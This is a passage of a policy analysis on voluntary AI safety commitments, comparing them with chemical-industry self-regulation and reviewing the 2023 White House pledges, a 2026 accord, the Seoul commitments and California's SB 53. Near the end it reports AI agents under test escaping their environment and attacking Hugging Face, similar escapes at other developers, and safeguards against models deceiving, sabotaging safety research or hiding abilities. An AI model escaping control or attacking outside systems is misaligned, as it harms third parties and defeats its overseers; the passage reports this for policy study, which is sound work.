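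The auditing criteria probably explain much of this. According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013), auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals could pass if its paperwork was good. Certification also had less to add by then, because government rules covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities in 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

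Certification may work better outside Responsible Care. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified facilities reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. ISO 14001 certification also covers management systems, so the limits of such audits cannot fully explain Responsible Care's results.

### The part played by regulators

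Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when facilities keep a promise to regulate themselves, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, and if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it.

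The finding about threats is compatible with King and Lenox's suspicion that a code needs sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", because a threat that pushes a company into making a promise is different from a penalty for breaking one. A company under threat has reason to sign whether or not it intends to comply, so its signature is little evidence of what it will do. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

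Governments can undermine this arrangement by rewarding companies for joining. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned workplace safety inspections than other companies, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, because accidents and complaints still triggered inspections. Even so, relaxing surveillance of companies that have signed a code is risky if close surveillance is what makes them keep their promises.

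### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring new laws for all of them. Outsiders can read a company's safety policy, but they rarely see how thoroughly its staff tested a model or whether a bad result delayed a release. A careless developer can therefore gain from signing the same promise as a careful one. If the promise required a process but no particular result, the careless developer could comply without making its models safer, just as chemical companies could comply with the pollution code without polluting less.

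Far fewer companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, than make chemicals, so each has a larger stake in its industry's reputation and less reason to free ride. The American nuclear power industry gives some grounds for optimism. It set up its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and King and Lenox, citing the political scientist Joseph Rees, describe that body as highly successful. But nuclear companies faced little competition, and a regulator backed their safety body. The body twice passed its assessments to the regulator, and one of the plants had to shut down. AI developers compete hard, and without such a regulator, a small group of them may behave more like the chemical companies.

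Measurement is a greater difficulty. No public register records AI developers' safety work as the Toxic Release Inventory records emissions, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to adopt a code at once, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Scores of how well AI companies keep their commitments cannot provide that comparison. King and Lenox could also follow the same 246 chemicals for ten years, while developers replace AI models within months.

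The most severe AI risks would, like chemical accidents, be rare, sudden and conspicuous events, so the accident results may be a better guide to them than the emissions results. The accident results suggest that a developer will keep a safety promise more readily when it would suffer much of the damage itself. The emissions results are a closer precedent for harms that fall mainly on other people.

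## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

The best-known American commitments on AI safety came out of agreements with the White House, unlike Responsible Care, which was the chemical industry's own initiative. In 2023 and 2024 President Biden's administration secured eight commitments from 16 companies, and in September 2026 President Trump's administration announced a shorter agreement with six. No law obliges the companies to keep either set of promises, and the Biden administration created no system for checking whether they did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the companies carried out the earlier set, scoring each company on what it had published.

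### The eight commitments

The White House first published the commitments in July 2023, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. For each commitment, the table gives a summary, the number of yes-or-no indicators Wang and colleagues divided it into, and the average score they gave the companies.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous abilities and flaws | 3 | 35% |
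| Information sharing | Work toward sharing information on risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff | 3 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish new models' abilities, limits and safety test results | 7 | 64% |
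| Societal risk research | Prioritise research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

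The promises did not cover every model. In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which already included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company some way behind the leaders could have released several new models without any of them being covered. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compared each new model with the company's own best, so it applied to such companies too. Under both versions, a model that is cheaper or faster than its predecessor but no more powerful is not covered, even if millions of people use it.

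The September text was looser in other respects. Companies now had to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The text also added that different companies have different responsibilities, but did not specify each company's.

Much of the wording is hard to violate. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information, to "invest in" security and to "prioritize" research. Any spending on security, however small, would count as investing in it. A few commitments are firmer, such as publishing a report on every significant new model within scope.

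The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments. Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, so the commitments nominally remain in effect.

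### From promises to indicators

The commitments include no test of whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote 30 indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies, for a total of 480 scores. Two team members independently scored each company on every indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements. They used only documents that the companies had published, with a cut-off of 31 December 2024.

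The commitment on model weights is a good illustration. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Wang and colleagues found three requirements in the text:

- keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment
- run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak them
- give access only to people whose jobs require it

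A company earned points only for measures specific to its models or their weights. General good practice in cloud security and restrictions on access to code or data did not count.

Anthropic earned the point for a secure environment by describing measures such as controls that need two people's approval, and the point for insider threats by indicating in its safety framework that it had an insider risk programme. It did not earn the point for access because it discussed access tools in the framework without specifically mentioning weights. OpenAI described a secure research environment and a system for controlling who could reach the weights, but the scorers found no evidence of an insider threat programme. Both companies therefore scored 67 percent, as did Microsoft.

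Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent for this commitment, with 11 companies at zero. Their detailed scores give an average of 23 percent, with 10 at zero. The scores differ because in the detailed version they gave Palantir full marks by default, since as far as they knew it did not develop frontier models. Without those three points, the average is 17 percent.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76 percent. Yes and no were almost equally common in the final scores, so random answers would have matched about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only about midway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. A company and its critics would have at least as much trouble agreeing on whether the company had kept its commitments.

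### The scores

Across all 30 indicators, the average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, scored an average of 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments.

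These two patterns describe nearly the same group of companies, because the forum's six members are six of the seven early signatories. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37 percent, below the September average. The forum's members include some of the world's largest companies, which can afford staff to write policies and reports. But money cannot be the whole explanation, since Apple is also wealthy and scored poorly.

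The high score for watermarking is partly an artefact, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically received full marks. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 percent, and six of them helped to run the body behind a shared standard for labelling where content comes from. Leaving out all the points that companies received by default lowers the overall average to about 50 percent. The overall score also gives heavy weight to public reporting, which has seven indicators, while model-weight security has only three. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average is 49 percent.

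All 16 companies had published what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this. Companies did much worse on commitments that gave them less to gain. None had a lasting programme to teach citizens about the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, through agreements with the testing centre now called CAISI. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given real authority to their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse and harmful content.

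### Disclosure and conduct

A zero in the study means the scorers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have done the work. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so they could fulfill the other seven without publishing evidence and still score badly.

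A score of zero is stronger evidence of neglect for some commitments than for others. Companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, so silence about how they protect model weights is weak evidence. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more. The commitment also covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta and Nvidia had published the weights of their main models. A zero for third-party reporting is stronger evidence, because a bounty for reporting weaknesses cannot work unless outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero for this commitment, and most of them probably had no bounty programme for their AI systems.

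Even for this commitment, the scoring is stricter than the promise. Companies agreed either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in their AI systems or to include those systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate indicators, so a company that did only one kept its promise but scored 50 percent. Accepting either option would raise the average for this commitment from 34 to 50 percent.

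Other scores are generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A published policy could earn a point whether or not anyone followed it, so a company that had decoupled its policies from its daily work could score very well.

An earlier investigation also relied on what companies chose to disclose. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and encouraging outside reports. Her findings broadly agree with theirs.

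Neither study can show what the commitments changed. Wang and colleagues scored no companies that had refused to sign, so they had no comparison group like the non-members in research on Responsible Care. They also had no scores from before July 2023. Some of the credited work would surely have happened anyway, since companies have always advertised what their products can do.

The evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office in January 2025, so the gaps in it are unlikely to be due to the change of administration. The commitments' vague wording and the lack of any check on them are more plausible causes, and both were there from the start.

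Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Precise:** a commitment should set a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company has reached it.
- **Targeted:** it should fit the company's role, so that a company that mostly uses other developers' models does not promise to guard weights it doesn't have.
- **Publicly verifiable:** companies should have to account for what they did, for example in a report six months after signing. The report should also make clear what they would have done without the commitment.

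Anthropic has drawn praise for keeping a web page that matches its actions to its promises. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to check, although the company still chooses what to put on it.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI executives at the White House and published a one-page agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The agreement is known both as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Every signatory except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

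In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as a response to an alarming series of safety failures. OpenAI's models had hacked into outside systems, and the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier.

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu, Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, each describe parts of it, and together they give this outline:

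1. The company adopts internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team has enough authority to deal with the risks it finds, including models that hack into other systems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the findings and the company's response.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The government announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers. Two of the signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario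 Amodei of Anthropic, called the agreement a start.

### Deadlines and outside assessors

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The deadlines below are those reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Both are Elon Musk's companies.

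| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check compliance |

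Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord has a task force of officials who go back to the companies after the signing ceremony. Bowen's reply to Pressman and Wildavsky suggests that such persistence can make a real difference. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the task force's influence depends on how much the companies want to please the administration.

None of the deadlines had passed when Stan reported them on 6 December, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would meet them. The wording gives the companies some leeway. They must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. They have promised only to "aim" for a board meeting.

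Two of the signatories had already given outside assessors access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

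OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These limits could matter a great deal if an assessor found something serious shortly before a release, because a report published a month late couldn't influence the decision to release the model.

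It is unclear whether either company will count these arrangements as the external audit that the accord requires. They may be a poor fit, because the accord's auditor is supposed to judge whether a company's controls work. An assessor whose agreed scope is one model or one type of risk could do excellent work and still be unable to judge that.

### The accord against the three recommendations

The accord is more precise than the commitments of 2023. Whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December is easier to establish than whether it has done enough on "protecting children". However, the accord specifies only what arrangements companies should make, not what those arrangements should achieve, and each company sets its own minimum standards. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness.

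Desai points out that the accord does not specify who may conduct assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore review controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules. But the criticism is sound, and the December deadlines did not define an acceptable auditor either.

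The accord is only partly better targeted than the 2023 commitments. Its six signatories are more alike than the 16 of 2023, some of which did not build frontier models. But Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, has the same obligations as the other five. The accord also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, even though both scored above average on the 2023 commitments and could presumably have complied fairly easily.

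The accord is weakest on public verification. Companies have to announce only one of the five steps with deadlines, the roadmap. The auditor could report to the board without the public learning anything, and the board committee is part of the company it oversees, even if its members are independent. METR and OpenAI's other assessors, who can publish their findings, come closer to what Wang and colleagues recommended.

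The internal team may be the most important step, and it is also the easiest to carry out in name only. Of the five accord signatories in the 2025 study, only Google could show that its trust and safety team had real authority. If the *New York Times* report is right, OpenAI staff warned of the danger and executives did not act. A company could form a new team by 31 December and give it no more influence than those staff had.

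### For and against voluntary measures

Voluntary measures are quick. The companies began carrying out the 2023 commitments, at least officially, on the day they announced them. Another set of promises took about two months to negotiate. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to ten principles for responsible development in December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles. Congress, by contrast, had still not agreed on a law three years after the 2023 commitments. Laws on AI can also go out of date before they pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress and a lack of consensus had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

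Flexibility is another advantage. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and use the same approach in several countries. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have given outside assessors different terms, and a legislator could compare the results before deciding what to require. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves questions open.

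Supporters can also defend voluntary commitments as a trial run for law. The Biden administration described its commitments that way, and the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". But a trial needs a record of its results, and the government never collected evidence on how companies had carried out the 2023 commitments. Four researchers had to reconstruct it from company websites and reports. No federal law followed, and the main federal successor so far is the accord, which is also voluntary. Trump still opposes a law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

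Critics think promises cannot change the incentives that make AI dangerous. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that developers race each other while the public bears the costs, and that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race will reduce the harm. A company that delays a release because of a bad audit would lose business to competitors that release on schedule. Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing, which may also weaken demand for a law.

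Short and Toffel's findings on industrial facilities suggest asking whether companies signed the accord without an explicit threat and whether anyone monitors them closely. The signatories faced little threat of federal legislation, so their signatures may reflect some real willingness. The accord still lacks close monitoring. The task force could provide some without a new law by publishing each auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the report's due date.

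## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and California's SB 53

No federal law followed the White House commitments of 2023, but part of a second set of voluntary commitments later became a legal requirement in California. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish and follow safety frameworks, which describe how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Researchers can therefore compare how companies behaved before and after a state could fine them.

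### What the companies promised

The signatories had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each framework to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Companies also had to explain how they chose the thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one.

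In their strongest promise, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can make it acceptable. Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has this ability, the company may add filters that block such requests. If users can easily get around the filters and the company has nothing better, it must withhold the model and, if training is still under way, stop work on it.

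The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carried this out, unless a report would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the public benefit justified. They repeated the eight White House commitments in shortened form.

Each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it gave its reasons publicly. The text named nobody to check the frameworks and set no penalty for failing to publish one. A long chain of approvals can't explain why some signatories published nothing, since a company can put a document on its own website.

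### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, and the UK government was still adding names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. The table shows the status of all 20 companies in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents.

| Result | Original 16 | Joined later |
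|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published neither | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately from the twelve companies with frameworks.

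Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise did not cause those. It probably affected other companies, since Meta and several others published theirs in the days before the French summit opened. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and published one in August 2025.

Some companies may not have published because they lacked staff or money, but Magic, a small start-up, did publish. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company well behind the leaders may have thought it had little to write about, even though it had promised to publish.

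The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, reported on 19 February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of the commitment. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published on time. Its assessment was harsher than METR's count because it judged what each document contained, while METR's index records only that a document exists.

### Thresholds on paper

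METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do all three. By this count, 6 of the original 16 signatories had put the core of the promise in writing. Cohere's framework does none of the three and deals mostly with problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

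METR records whether a framework contains an element but does not grade how firm it is, and firmness varies considerably. Meta's framework made a definite commitment that if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". But whether a model reached the threshold depended on how far it would "uniquely enable" an attack with catastrophic results. A model as dangerous as a competitor's could therefore fall below the threshold, because an attacker could use the competitor's model instead. Meta also promised to protect dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

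xAI took a different approach and set numerical thresholds, so an outsider with the test results could tell whether a model had crossed one. However, its framework describes these as thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and METR found no conditions under which xAI would halt development. xAI's thresholds are easier to check than Meta's, but crossing one commits the company to less.

Google added a different kind of condition in its February 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Concern about competitors is reasonable for a company in a race, but the Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' actions.

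*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks and found that the commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18 percent, while a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54 percent.

### Releases without safety documents

Publishing a framework once is easier than producing evidence for every new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which reports a model's limits and test results. Google told TechCrunch, a news site, that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the public began using the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians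 accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without publishing such a document. The company said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

Neither release clearly breached the Seoul commitments. The text requires public reporting but sets no deadline for documents on a particular model, and it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. One company defended itself by calling its model "experimental", and the other by calling its model "not frontier". The text gives nobody the authority to reject such a classification.

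### What SB 53 requires

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a law on severe AI risks, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. Wiener then combined two of Bowen's tactics, trying again and asking for less, and Newsom signed the narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large frontier developers." Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that a "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

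| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Large developers must publish one and comply with it |
| A model too dangerous to make safe | Do not develop or deploy it | No general ban |
| Changes to the framework | Give reasons in public | Publish and explain within 30 days |
| Documents on each model | Report capabilities and limits, with no deadline | Publish a report by the time of deployment |
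| Serious incidents | No specific duty | Report to the state within 15 days |
| Failure | No stated consequence | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 turned the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty, but not the promise to halt development. A framework must cover matters such as risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). But each company decides where its thresholds lie and what happens when a model crosses one, and its framework need not include a rule for halting development.

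SB 53's duty to report on individual models is firmer than anything in the Seoul text. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must assess the risks of models they use internally too, and regularly report the results to California's Office of Emergency Services, as O'Melveny, another law firm, explains. Under this law, Google probably could not have defended a three-week reporting delay by calling a public release experimental.

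The attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties. The law also bars retaliation against staff who report dangers, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that a successful whistleblower can obtain only a court order and legal fees. Someone who loses a job for reporting a danger therefore gets no damages under the act.

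Legislators weakened several of these provisions late in the process. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed the changes in its analysis of the bill:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of incident now count only if they actually cause harm.
- Companies no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and the summaries they send to the state are confidential.
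- A false or misleading statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI (2025) sought a different kind of concession in an August 2025 letter, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

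A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Fines for multiple violations could add up, but the bad publicity would probably hurt a leading developer more than the fine.

### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of a violation within six weeks of the law's taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework required special safeguards to keep such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated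 California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the dispute.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also said the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process.

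This defence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI published its interpretation just when the stricter reading would have impeded a release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. Calvin had an interest in seeing the law enforced, but OpenAI had at least as strong an interest in the more lenient reading.

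The dispute resembles Lauren Edelman's account of civil rights law, except that under SB 53 the company writes the rule as well as interpreting it. OpenAI could lawfully have amended its framework and explained the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law lets a company follow a plan "of your choice".

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty appears to have followed by early December 2026, though that does not mean OpenAI's reading was right.

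### The Hugging Face attack

A far more serious event fell outside the law's reporting rules. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

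OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. California held that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A likely reason is the late amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger the law either.

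In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition is narrow and might not cover an agent that used someone else's computers without reaching confidential data. Even so, the change would close the gap that the attack had exposed, and OpenAI was the first major developer to make such a request.

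California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

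No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). The spokesperson added that the company took the matter seriously and had worked constructively with the attorney general.

Bonta based the suit on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's title page does not mention SB 53. The unfair competition law lets prosecutors rely on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. But the older laws fit the facts better. They apply to conduct during testing, and a court can order OpenAI to stop a nuisance, which would matter far more to the company than a $1 million fine. In the same month, four advocacy groups used the unfair competition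 law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) claims that the five companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, although most of them had published frameworks presented as such plans.

### New York, Illinois and the sponsors' appeal

New York and Illinois have passed comparable laws. New York's RAISE Act of 2025 built on SB 53. Illinois's 2026 law is, according to the California State Senate, the first in the United States to require third-party safety audits. SB 53 lacks this requirement, a weakness it shares with Responsible Care in its early years. The usefulness of the Illinois audits will depend largely on what the auditors examine, as it did with Responsible Care's later audits.

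On 3 September 2026, five legislators behind the three laws called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement, verifiable by third parties, on the pace of AI development. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) described such coordination as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The legislators did not regard it as a replacement for legislation, but they were asking companies for another voluntary commitment eight months after the first of the three laws took effect.

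### Effects on paperwork and on conduct

SB 53 has probably improved what companies publish. It doesn't explain why the frameworks exist, since all twelve on METR's list came out before January 2026. The better evidence comes from safety reports on individual models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a report, but published one with GPT-5.3-Codex, which critics could use to argue that the company had broken its own rules. This one comparison proves little, particularly as OpenAI had published such reports for most of its major models before any law required them.

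The *AI Safety Index* (2026) had similar findings. Published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme AI risks, it found that companies' frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached, but that provisions for making companies follow them were weak. The EU's rules were also pushing companies to write fuller documents at the time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to California's law.

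Companies have a worse record on the promise to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks contained all the core elements in December 2025. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, but it doesn't release them from the promise not to build a model whose risks they cannot contain.

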